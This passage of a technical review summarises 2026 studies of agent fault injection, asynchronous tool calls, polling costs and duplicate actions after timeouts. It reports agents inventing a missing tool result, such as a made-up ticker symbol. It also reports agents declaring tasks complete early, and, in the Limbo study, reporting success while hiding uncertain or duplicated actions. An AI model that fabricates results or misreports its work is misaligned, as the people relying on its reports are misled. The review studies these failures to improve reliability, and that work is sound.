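In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a one-second delay to a single model call in ChatDev, a system of cooperating programming agents, and runs took 48 seconds longer on average. A one-second delay to a message between agents added 59 seconds. The medians were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds. These delays do not change the text that the models read, so much of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.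 The experiment did not measure whether the delays affected task success.

None of the three tests of tool results required the model to choose its next step while a result was still pending. AsyncTool tests that situation, and Limbo tests what agents can find out about an action after a timeout.

### What does a passed test prove?

An agent can pass a fault-injection test without encountering a fault. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs meant to include faults had none, either because the agent called no tools or because an intermittent fault never occurred. These runs averaged 6.93 for task completion, compared with 2.72 for the rest. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 of 16,200 runs for the same reason.

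The problem also affects Gupta's 79 successes in 80. At the setting used, each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault, so a run of four calls had a 46% chance of having none. Gupta's main experiment gives a better measure of recovery, as the simpler of two agent designs recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that when faults occur in individual tool steps, a task with more steps is more likely to have at least one. A lower score on long tasks may therefore reflect more faults rather than worse recovery.

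*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a fault only if the altered result reached the agent, which happened in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. It then checks whether the agent also received evidence against the false result before using it. All the faults tested are content faults, and the agents ran on two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

In one of their tests, an agent changes a flight reservation. The test program blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but this total combines two very different groups:

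| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Most of the failures therefore came from not checking in time, and only 17 came from disregarding evidence the agent already had. Models differed greatly in whether they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it in 30. When He and colleagues removed a small cue in the interface that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which agents relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

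He and colleagues also distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing a false claim later and repairing its effects. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came too late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence in time but relied on the report anyway, it still endorsed the report at the end. A test of only the agent's final statement would count the 26 runs as recoveries, even if the agent had already acted on the false report and never undone the effects.

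## What do agents do while a result is still on its way?

When a deployment takes twenty minutes, a harness can hold the tool call open until the work is done. The model does not run in the meantime and receives the result when the deployment finishes. The harness can instead return control to the model immediately, so the model has to choose its next step without the result. Developers call this an asynchronous tool call. It lets an agent do other work while it waits, but some agents invent the missing result, some end the task while the job is still running, and some run up large bills by checking repeatedly.

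### How an asynchronous call works

In the deployment example, the steps are:

1. The model writes a call to deploy version 2.4. The call has an identifier, such as "call 7".
2. The harness starts the deployment and immediately returns an interim reply to call 7: "Deployment started, job 81".
3. The model writes its next reply. It can work on something else, look up job 81, wait, or end its turn.
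4. When the deployment finishes, the harness adds the outcome to the context with the label "job 81". The model reads it the next time the harness runs the model.

The interface requires a result for every call, and the interim reply fills that place. The real outcome therefore has to enter the context later, either as a separate message or as the result of another call that checks the job's status. The job number links the outcome to the original request. Without it, an agent that has started two deployments and reads only "deployment failed" cannot tell which one to repair.

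In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe "submit-and-poll" tools as one way to add such calls to a harness that lacks them. They also recommend that tools mark an instrument as busy and reject further commands until it is free, which protects the equipment if an agent sends a second command before the first has finished.

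*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller set of rules for voice assistants, where a pause of several seconds is awkward. The model numbers each call, and the harness inserts the result under the same number as soon as it arrives, interrupting the model if necessary. A model with nothing to do writes a special "pause" action. If the harness discards the result of a cancelled call, it tells the model not to wait for one. Calls that only read information can start before the user has finished speaking, but calls that change something must wait until the request is complete and the model has stopped revising its plan. With strong cloud models, the method made agents 1.3 to 1.7 times faster with a minor loss of accuracy.

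The harness in this design rejects a pause if the user has finished speaking and no call is outstanding. It also rejects a final answer given before the user has finished. Its list of forbidden actions does not include giving a final answer while a call is outstanding.

### AsyncTool

AsyncTool (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of what agents do while waiting for a result. It gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once, using 712 combinations built from 358 single tasks, including managing files, trading shares and planning trips. The model can make one call per turn. Each call first returns a note that the function is being executed, and in the paper's worked example the real result arrives one turn later. A good strategy is to switch between tasks. For example, the agent can request a company's ticker symbol, open a folder for the other task while that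 request is pending, and then use the symbol to look up the share price.

A combination counts as solved only if the agent makes every required call and leaves the right final state in all of its tasks. GPT-4.1 solved the most combinations (38.06%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.44%), GPT-4o (31.74%) and GPT-5 (31.32%). Among the open-weight models in the main comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus solved the most (28.93%) and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest (1.26%). The scores are low largely because the scoring is strict. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks, and at that rate it would solve about 36% of the combinations if its successes were independent.

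To find the effect of the delay itself, one has to compare the same tasks with immediate results. The paper's appendices allow this for four open-weight models:

| Model | Solved with immediate results | Solved with delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40% | 31% |

When tool results were delayed, the three weaker models lost more than half of their successes, and the strongest lost about a fifth. This suggests that delay does less harm to stronger models, but four models are too few to show that this is generally true.

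Shi and colleagues also varied the length of the delay. These are the percentages solved by the four proprietary models that they tested under every setting:

| Delay | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 turn, at random | 34.6 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Main test | 38.1 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 25.6 | 32.0 |
| 1 or 2 turns, at random | 29.5 | 29.4 | 28.8 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
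| 2 turns | 26.4 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 30.8 | 27.4 |

The average falls by about five percentage points for each extra turn of delay. The ranking of the models is much less certain than this overall decline, because GPT-4.1 has a clear lead only in the main test, and Qwen-Max does better with a two-turn delay than in the main test.

Part of that decline may come from the test's instructions. The prompt requires the model to call one function in each round or declare that everything is complete, with no option to wait. With two tasks and a one-turn delay, the model can alternate between them. With a two-turn delay, it soon has nothing useful to do, so it has to make an unnecessary call or take the next step too early. Hooper and colleagues' design avoids this problem by including a "pause" action.

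Shi and colleagues most stress the failure of taking the next step too early. In one example, the task was to buy shares in a company called Alpha Tech. The model asked for the ticker symbol, received the interim note, and immediately requested the share price for "ATGL", a symbol it had made up. The real symbol was ALPH. Another model used a file tool on the share-trading task. A third model finished two of its three tasks and declared everything complete without starting the remaining one. Neglecting a task was more common with three tasks than with two, and it almost disappeared in models of around 70 billion parameters.

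Switching often between tasks was not enough to do well, since some weak models also switched often but lost track of what each task needed. Showing the model one successful run in advance raised Llama 3.1 8B from 1.3% to 6.7% and Qwen2.5 72B from 31.0% to 34.6%, so some of the failures may have come from an unfamiliar format.

AsyncTool tests whether a model waits for a value that its next call needs, but not whether it waits for its last result before it stops and reports success. In the paper's example of a correct run, the model orders 20 shares, reads only that the order is being executed, and declares all tasks complete. By that standard, the deploying agent could declare its task complete after reading "Deployment started, job 81".

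### Slow effects and reordered results

The models in AsyncTool date from 2025 or earlier, as does *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025), a test that can look like evidence about late results. In it, language models prepare meals in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks when the ingredients were already cooked, but only 11% when it had to cook some of them and could do other work in the meantime.

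In Robotouille, though, the agent received the current state of the kitchen after every action, so only the effects of its actions were delayed, not the results it received. Tasks with cooking also needed more steps, 43 on average instead of 30. On the three simplest recipes, where the main change was one ingredient that had to be cooked, success still fell from 77% to 30%, but these recipes also became 11 to 13 steps longer. More than half of the failures in the cooking tasks came from breaking the rule that a work station can hold only one item. The 36-point gap is therefore better evidence of difficulty with planning in a crowded kitchen than of the effects of missing information.

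There is even less evidence on results that arrive out of order. Shi and colleagues say feedback in AsyncTool can arrive out of order, but the model makes one call per turn and the random delays differ by at most one turn. The result of a later call can therefore arrive in the same turn as the result of an earlier one, but not a turn before it.

A newer benchmark, *Async-RBench* (2026), has a main agent hand work to several subagents on 200 tasks. In one mode, the main agent receives each result separately while it continues working. In the other, it receives all the results together once the last subagent finishes. Both modes use the same tasks, workflows and resource limits, and each agent attempts every task three times per mode. This design measures the effect of the delivery method well, but the timing of the results changes along with their order.

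None of these benchmarks delivers the same results at the same step in two different orders, so they provide no estimate of how much harm reordering does by itself. A harness can easily reduce the risk by including the time of each observation in its text. In the earlier example of a deployment and a lookup that ran in parallel, this would show the model that "live version: 2.3" was the older of the two results.

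### Ending the turn while a job is running

An agent that has started a long job may end its turn as if a person were there to continue the conversation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 scientific research tasks without supervision. In one run, Qwen3.7-max started a set of solar forecasting models in the background, wrote that it would check the results as soon as they finished, and asked what the user would like to focus on next.

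The run had no user to read the reply, which would have been reasonable in an ordinary chat. The reply contained no tool call, so the turn ended and the harness killed the background job. The run scored zero because the agent had submitted nothing.

A run with Claude Sonnet 5 ended in much the same way, although the agent worked more carefully. It measured the training speed of its model three times, including once on real data, and lowered its estimate accordingly. It then started the training in the background and called a tool that schedules a wake-up. The tool returned a message that the harness would run the agent again, so the agent ended its turn. The session closed before the wake-up, and the training process was destroyed along with its container. The run's status file still recorded a success because the container had exited without an error.

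Fei and colleagues blame the agent for relying on an unverified guarantee from a tool that was not on its list of permitted tools. But the tool's reply was false, and a harness that can close a session while a wake-up is pending should not offer wake-ups.

The paper classes the Qwen run as an "environment interaction failure", a category that includes killed jobs and other mistakes. An AI judge, whose labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts, found a clear failure of this kind in 96 of the 800 runs. The choice of model made a large difference even within the same harness. Among the six models run in Claude Code, the count ranged from 3 in 100 runs for MiniMax M3 to 29 in 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

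A harness can also prevent the problem. Joshi points out that a harness cannot check for pending background work first if a plain text reply ends the turn, but it can if the model has to call a finishing tool. *Scientist World* (2026), a system for automated research, does not let the agent launch jobs. Instead, the agent ends each turn by writing a file that either requests the next job or stops. The system runs the job and wakes the agent when something changes, such as a job finishing or a build failing. Ending a turn is therefore the normal way to wait, and it cannot leave a job running with nothing tracking it.

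Agents also make the opposite mistake and stop jobs that are working properly. A job that prints nothing may be slow, stuck or waiting for someone to type an answer, and agents sometimes judge which on poor evidence. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes four instances in which an agent stopped a training run after claiming it had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. The agents had mistaken the job's total CPU time for elapsed time. CPU time adds up the time each processor core spends working, so a program that keeps 32 cores busy uses 32 minutes of it every minute. An interim reply that included the elapsed time would prevent this confusion.

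Stopping jobs can also slow down later ones. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.2 found that an image-restoration model took over a minute for a single step and then hung. It concluded that such models did not work properly on that graphics processor and settled for a weaker model after about 100 wasted tool calls. The cause was leftovers of processes the agent had killed earlier, which it had noted in its log but not acted on.

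### What polling costs

An agent that keeps its turn open can poll, which means asking repeatedly whether the job has finished. Each poll takes a model call, and the model reads the whole context again each time. Suppose the context has *c* tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) at the first poll, and each poll adds *k* tokens. The first poll reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *k*, and the last of *n* polls reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*k*. Together they read

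*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of polls, and the second with its square. Frequent polling finds the result sooner, because the average lag between the end of the job and the next poll is half the polling interval. For a one-hour job with a starting context of 20,000 tokens and 200 tokens added per poll, the trade-off is:

| Polling interval | Polls | Input tokens read | Average lag |
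|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 240 | 10.5 million | 7.5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 60 | 1.55 million | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 253,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 81,000 | 7.5 minutes |

The bill also depends on caching, which lets a provider charge less for text that the model has recently read. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $1.00 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.10 for cached ones. At those rates, the 240 polls would cost about $10.50 without caching and $1.10 if the cache worked every time, excluding the price of the output.

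The best polling interval depends on how much a delay matters. If an agent polls every *p* seconds during a job that takes *T* seconds, each poll costs *a* and each second of lag costs *b*, the total cost is about *aT*/*p* + *bp*/2, which is lowest when *p* = √(2*aT*/*b*). Suppose a poll costs 2 cents, an hour of delay costs $36 and the job takes an hour. The agent should then poll every two minutes, which costs 60 cents for the polls and 60 cents for the average lag. For a job four times as long, the interval should double. The calculation leaves out the growth of the context, which favours somewhat longer intervals.

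If the agent does not know how long the job will take, it can double the interval after each poll, as programs often do before retrying a failed request. For a one-hour job, the agent would poll after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 minutes, using six model calls and detecting the end of the job three minutes late. In the worst case, the job ends just after a poll, and the agent detects this after a delay about as long as the job itself.

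Polling takes far fewer model calls when ordinary code does it inside the tool. The agents in Tan and colleagues' experiment could rewrite their own harness mid-task. One agent's command tool returned while long software builds were still running, so each further wait took another model call. The agent changed the tool to wait up to 180 seconds and return as soon as the command ended. In another run, after a similar change, a single call covered a build, five test runs and the checks on their output. For waits of this length, holding the call open is simpler than any asynchronous arrangement, and the model receives the result before it has to decide anything.

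### Waiting for an event

The same idea works for longer waits if the tool has a specific condition to check for. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two waiting tools on 100 tasks in imitations of common web applications. A typical task is to watch a jobs page and apply when a suitable position appears. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

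One tool, sleep, pauses the agent for a number of seconds that the model chooses. The other, wait_for, takes a description of the awaited event and a time limit. Once a second, ordinary code compares the text of the page with an earlier copy. Only when something new has appeared does the tool ask the model whether this is the awaited event. The results for GPT-5.4, which ran with a low reasoning setting, were:

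| | wait_for, up to 10 minutes | sleep, up to 10 minutes | wait_for, up to 40 minutes | sleep, up to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

The difference in cost is clear. Agents with the sleep tool often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, and their median cost quadrupled when the tasks became four times as long. On the longer tasks, they reacted about 16 seconds sooner but cost almost ten times as much. The difference in success is less certain because chance could easily explain a gap of seven tasks in 100, and a gap of 13 is borderline.

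Many of the failures with sleep happened because the agent stopped too early. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 6 of the 20 tasks in which no event occurred when it used sleep, but in only 1 when it used wait_for. It sometimes ended by reporting that it had checked and not found what the user wanted, although the task was to keep watching. In the 40-minute version, most failures with sleep were also early stops. Each poll gives the model another chance to stop, and agents that used sleep had many more of these chances.

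GPT-5.4 did worse with wait_for than with sleep on tasks that required it to keep opening messages or pages to find new information. It succeeded on 60% of them with sleep and 50% with wait_for, which watches only the current page. The two older or smaller models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 9B, solved about the same number of tasks with either tool, although wait_for still halved their costs.

### Being woken by a notification

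With both of those tools, the agent's program keeps running during the wait. In a system with notifications, the agent ends its turn, and the harness starts a new one when the event it is waiting for happens. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe such a system at their company, Corvic, in *The Agent Board*. An agent posts a note on a shared board about what it is waiting for and what it will do next, then stops. When another agent, the Board Keeper, learns that a job has finished, it reads the notes and posts the news to the tasks waiting for it, which wakes their agents.

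In their analysis, waiting on the board takes two turns, one to post the note and one to resume, however long the wait. Holding the call open takes only one turn, so it is better for short waits, but it fails if the job outlasts the call's time limit.

Hunt and colleagues checked these costs in a simulation with a small language model, a simulated clock and a job that returned a six-character code. The polling agents checked every 15 simulated minutes. The "stateless" version read only the current status at each poll, without the record of earlier ones. The external watcher was an ordinary script that called the agent once, when the job ended. The average numbers of tokens per task were:

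| Method | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling with full history | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Stateless polling | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| External watcher | 203 | 204 | 202 | 205 | 212 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 897 | 923 |

Holding the call open used 288 tokens for the ten-minute job. It failed for all longer jobs, but only because the simulation assumed a 60-minute limit.

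The figures for polling with full history follow the formula derived above quite closely. Fitting the formula to the 12-hour and 24-hour figures gives a starting context of about 150 tokens that grows by 30 with each poll, which predicts about 6,000 tokens for the four-hour job, compared with the 6,169 measured. A real agent's context is often a hundred times larger, so each poll would use far more tokens than in the simulation.

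The plain watcher beat the board at every duration, using less than a quarter of the tokens and waking the agent after an average of 1.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the board has the advantage of waiting for conditions described in ordinary language and leaving a record that people and other agents can read. An agent waiting for one known job needs neither feature, so its harness can run the watcher script instead.

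Notifications can fail too. A classic problem is that a job finishes just before the agent starts watching it, so the agent misses the notification. Corvic's system therefore wakes the Board Keeper whenever an agent starts watching a task, to check for events that have already happened.

A notification can also go missing because the Board Keeper fails to detect that an agent was waiting for it. In a second simulation, with 300 artificial boards, an agent was waiting for the finished job in 250 cases. The Board Keeper woke the right agent in 241 of them and nobody in the other nine. It never woke the wrong agent. A simple keyword search missed 132 of the 250. These boards were easy, with at most seven waiting tasks each, so the Board Keeper's miss rate of 3.6% may be higher in practice.

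An agent can't tell a missed notification from a job that is still running, so without a time limit it would wait forever for a notification it had missed. An occasional poll prevents this. If the deployment normally takes twenty minutes, the harness can wake the agent after forty if no notification has come, and the agent can then look up job 81. This adds one turn, and only in the rare cases where it is needed.

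A notification can arrive promptly and still report the wrong outcome. Hunt and colleagues also examined 16 real cases in which one agent had delegated work to another through the board. Three had failed, but the board listed all three as done.

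## After a timeout, can an agent find out whether its action happened?

After a timeout, an agent can often confirm that its action happened by checking for its effect. Confirming that the action did not happen is harder, because the request may still be on its way.

Suppose the deploying agent posts its release announcement and the chat tool times out after 30 seconds. The agent can list the latest messages in the channel to see whether the announcement is there. This is a read-back, a query made after an action to see whether it took effect.

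| What happened to the request | What the read-back shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost it, so the service never executed it | No announcement | Post again |
| The service executed it, but the reply got lost (a *lost acknowledgement*) | The announcement | Move on |
| It is in a queue, and the service will execute it in a minute (a *late commit*) | No announcement yet | Not post again |

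The read-back identifies the lost acknowledgement, but the other two cases look identical even though they require opposite actions. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls such cases observation-equivalent. The response has the same probability in both, and every read returns the same result until the effect becomes visible.

### The Limbo sandbox

Li built a test environment called Limbo to measure what agents do in these cases. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents work through twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers and notifying the finance team, and each instruction ends by asking for every action to happen exactly once. The test program attaches a fault to one particular write, meaning a call that changes something. The faults that can lead to duplicates are:

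- *Lost acknowledgement:* the agent reads "timeout", but the service has executed the request.
- *Misleading error:* the agent reads "HTTP 500", a general server error, but the service has executed the request.
- *Partial batch:* the agent reads "timeout" after the service has stored half of several database rows.
- *Late commit:* the agent reads "timeout", and the request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In a second version the delay is anywhere between 40 seconds and two hours.
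- *Redelivery:* the network delivers the request twice, the service executes it twice, and the agent reads an ordinary success message.

In other episodes, the service never executes the request or clearly refuses it, with an error such as "too many requests". These episodes show whether an agent avoids duplicates only because it never retries.

The services differ in their tool contracts, which set out what a caller can do and rely on. Billing lists every charge immediately, the email service's Sent folder can lag two minutes behind, and one social platform has no way to list posts. Agents can also wait in simulated time, or escalate to a simulated operator who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

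Ordinary code grades each episode against a ledger of every effect that took place, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. A test of only the final state would miss that duplicate. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in a minimal harness and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

### Why checking first is not enough

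Li proves that no agent can always handle a timeout correctly by reading back and repeating the request only if the effect is missing. The proof uses two cases in which the same request times out. In the first, the service never executes the request. In the second, the service executes it after a further delay δ, and the effect becomes visible after a visibility lag λ. The proof applies to any agent that always completes the task in the first case within some time *T*.

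1. In the first world, only a second request can complete the task, so the agent sends one by time *T*.
2. In the second world, every read before δ + λ returns the same result as in the first.
3. If δ is longer than *T* + λ, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds by the time it sends the second request. It therefore sends that request in the second world too.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, and the action has happened twice.

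The condition in step 3 is stricter than necessary. The two worlds look alike until δ + λ, so it is enough for that sum to exceed *T*. A long visibility lag can therefore cause a duplicate even if the original action took effect before the agent looked.

Retrying only some of the time doesn't help either. An agent that completes the task in the first world with probability *q* creates a duplicate in the second with probability at least *q*. For example, an agent that leaves the task undone 30% of the time in the first world duplicates it at least 70% of the time in the second.

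The proof doesn't apply if the agent knows a limit on the delay. If every request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then trust what it reads. But none of Limbo's tools documents such a limit, and Li writes that few real interfaces do.

It also stops applying if someone can see the request itself. *RetryBench* (2026) likewise treats a separate authoritative observation as the only evidence that rules out a later commit. Limbo's operator provides such an observation, but a human colleague who opens the same chat channel and finds it empty knows no more than the agent. The simulated operator's slow reply may also help, because a request delayed by 90 seconds has already taken effect when the answer arrives after 15 minutes.

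The remaining option is an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the service carries out repeats under the same label only once. Message labels in the Alternating Bit protocol do the same job. An agent can repeat the request under the same key until it gets a reply, without needing to find out which copy took effect. The original, the repeats and any redelivered copies all carry the same key, so at most one of them takes effect, and repeating until a reply arrives ensures that at least one does.

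For this to work, the first request must already carry the key, and the service must answer repeats with the original outcome and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. It must also keep the key long enough to outlast the delay. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework that keeps keys for 24 hours by default, which would easily cover Limbo's longest delay. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that preventing duplicates and resolving uncertainty are separate properties, so a key that only blocks repeats is not enough to establish the outcome.

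### How often agents duplicated an action

These are the percentages of episodes with a duplicate in the minimal harness, where agents had no special help:

| Model | Lost acknowledgement, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit (90 seconds) | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
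| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. When only the acknowledgement was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked whether it had happened before trying again. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini duplicated it in 18%. With a misleading error, the rates rose to 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the two weaker ones. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

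With late commits, the frontier rate rises to 56%. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing, posted again, listed the posts again, and reported the task complete. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, escalated instead of guessing and left only one post.

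The redelivery rates are almost identical because nothing in these episodes prompts an agent to react. It sends a request, reads that it succeeded and moves on. Only a key sent in advance, or an action that is harmless to repeat, prevents the duplicate. About a quarter of the writes that Limbo targets accept a key or are harmless to repeat, which accounts for the 26% of episodes without a duplicate. The 74% duplicate rate therefore reflects Li's choice of services more than anything about the models, and would change with a different mix of tools.

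When the service had never executed the request, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and duplicated something in only 0.6%, so they were not simply too eager to repeat actions. They also could not tell whether a timed-out request had taken effect. Li compared pairs of episodes that differed only in this respect, and the agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical episode.

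However, the instruction to act exactly once reduced duplicates. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models, which rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models rose from 4% to 7%. Few people end an ordinary request with this instruction, so duplicates may be more common in everyday use than the table shows.

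Agents also did not take noticeably more care with actions they could not undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an email or comment without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. In 80% they also listed no actions with uncertain outcomes, although the reporting tool prompted them to list any. A person reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or post. In the redelivery episodes, the agent had no reason to look for one either, so part of the 90% is due to missing information, not careless reporting.

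### Why the agents that waited still duplicated

Some agents waited before checking. In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least 60 seconds before it repeated the request, and all 123 ended in a duplicate.

Nearly all of them involved a service with a visibility lag. The agents had read the maximum lag in the tool's description and waited that long after the error. But the lag starts only when the request takes effect. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds, takes effect after 90, and appears in the Sent folder 120 seconds after that. An agent that waits 120 seconds after the error checks the folder at 150 seconds, but the email doesn't appear until 210.

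In general, an agent that waits out the lag λ checks at (time of error) + λ, and the effect appears at (time of effect) + λ. The lag is the same in both, so the agent checks too early whenever the request takes effect after the error, which is the definition of a late commit.

The 100% failure rate covers only agents that repeated the request, so it doesn't show that waiting is useless. An agent that waited long enough to see the email would have had no reason to send another, so it would not be among the 123. In another 84 late-commit episodes, the agent never repeated the request, and 99% of them ended with the action done exactly once.

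A visibility lag also causes duplicates when the request has already taken effect. Li found that when an acknowledgement was lost and the agent read back before repeating the request, duplicates followed in 13.4% of cases where the service's listing lagged and 0.8% where it was always current. Across a wider set of faults, removing every statement about lags from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

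### When there is no way to check

Frontier models created fewer duplicates when they could not check at all. These figures combine lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, late commits and partial batches:

| What the service offers | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action is harmless to repeat | 0% |
| It accepts an idempotency key | 1.5% |
| An up-to-date read-back | 28% |
| A read-back that lags | 31% |
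| No read-back | 13% |

When the agents had no read-back to check whether an action had happened, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. When they had one, they used it in 89% to 96% of episodes. If the request was still pending, they found nothing and took that as proof that the action had failed.

Li concludes that a read-back that cannot show lagging or pending effects is worse than none. The conclusion fits these results, but only one of Limbo's endpoints, publishing on the platform X, has no read-back, and it appears in only one of the twelve kinds of task. The result also depends on having a well-informed operator on call and on late commits making up a large share of the faults. If nearly all timeouts were lost acknowledgements, frontier models with an up-to-date read-back would hardly ever duplicate anything, and removing the read-back would only add 15-minute waits for the operator.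 A better fix is to have the read-back show how recent its data is and whether any requests are pending.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li also moved the waiting out of the model and into software around it. When an agent tries to repeat a request whose outcome is unknown, the software holds the repeat until the assumed maximum delay plus the documented lag has passed since the agent sent the original. It then reads the state back and lets the repeat through only if the effect is still missing.

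Li tested this with late commits on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task without duplicates, then the average simulated episode length. The "guard" is software that attaches keys wherever a service accepts them and checks before allowing a repeat.

| Method | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
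|---|---|---|
| No help | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Assume at most 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Assume at most 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Assume at most 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Assume at most 15 minutes | not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Assume at most 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Software that can see pending requests | 100%, 2.3 min | 99%, 19.5 min |
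| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |
| Keys on every write, plus guard | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

With a fixed delay, waiting works very well once the assumed limit exceeds the true one. It works even better than keys, but takes two or three minutes longer. A service could therefore solve most of the problem by documenting a limit of two minutes, without changing how it handles requests.

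Waiting is much less attractive when delays are long and variable. The delays in the right-hand column follow a log-uniform distribution, and one hour was long enough in only 82% of sampled cases. By the formula for that distribution, covering 99% of delays takes about an hour and 54 minutes. No delay in the test exceeds two hours, so a two-hour wait would have covered them all, but an agent can't rely on such a maximum with a real service. Even software that could see pending requests and waited exactly as long as necessary took 19.5 minutes per episode. With keys, an episode took about one minute, because the agent can repeat the request immediately.

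The advantage of keys extends to the other faults. In Limbo's normal setting, only billing and one social platform accept them. Li ran the same four models again with keys available on every write that is unsafe to repeat. Agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The percentages with duplicates were:

| Fault | Normal tools | Normal tools, guard | Keys on every write | Keys on every write, guard |
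|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Misleading error | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Partial batch | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late commit | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 74 | 7 | 0 |

The duplicates that remained after late commits came from agents that used keys wrongly. In 432 cases an agent repeated the request under its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness should fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

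### Is it up to the model, the harness or the tool?

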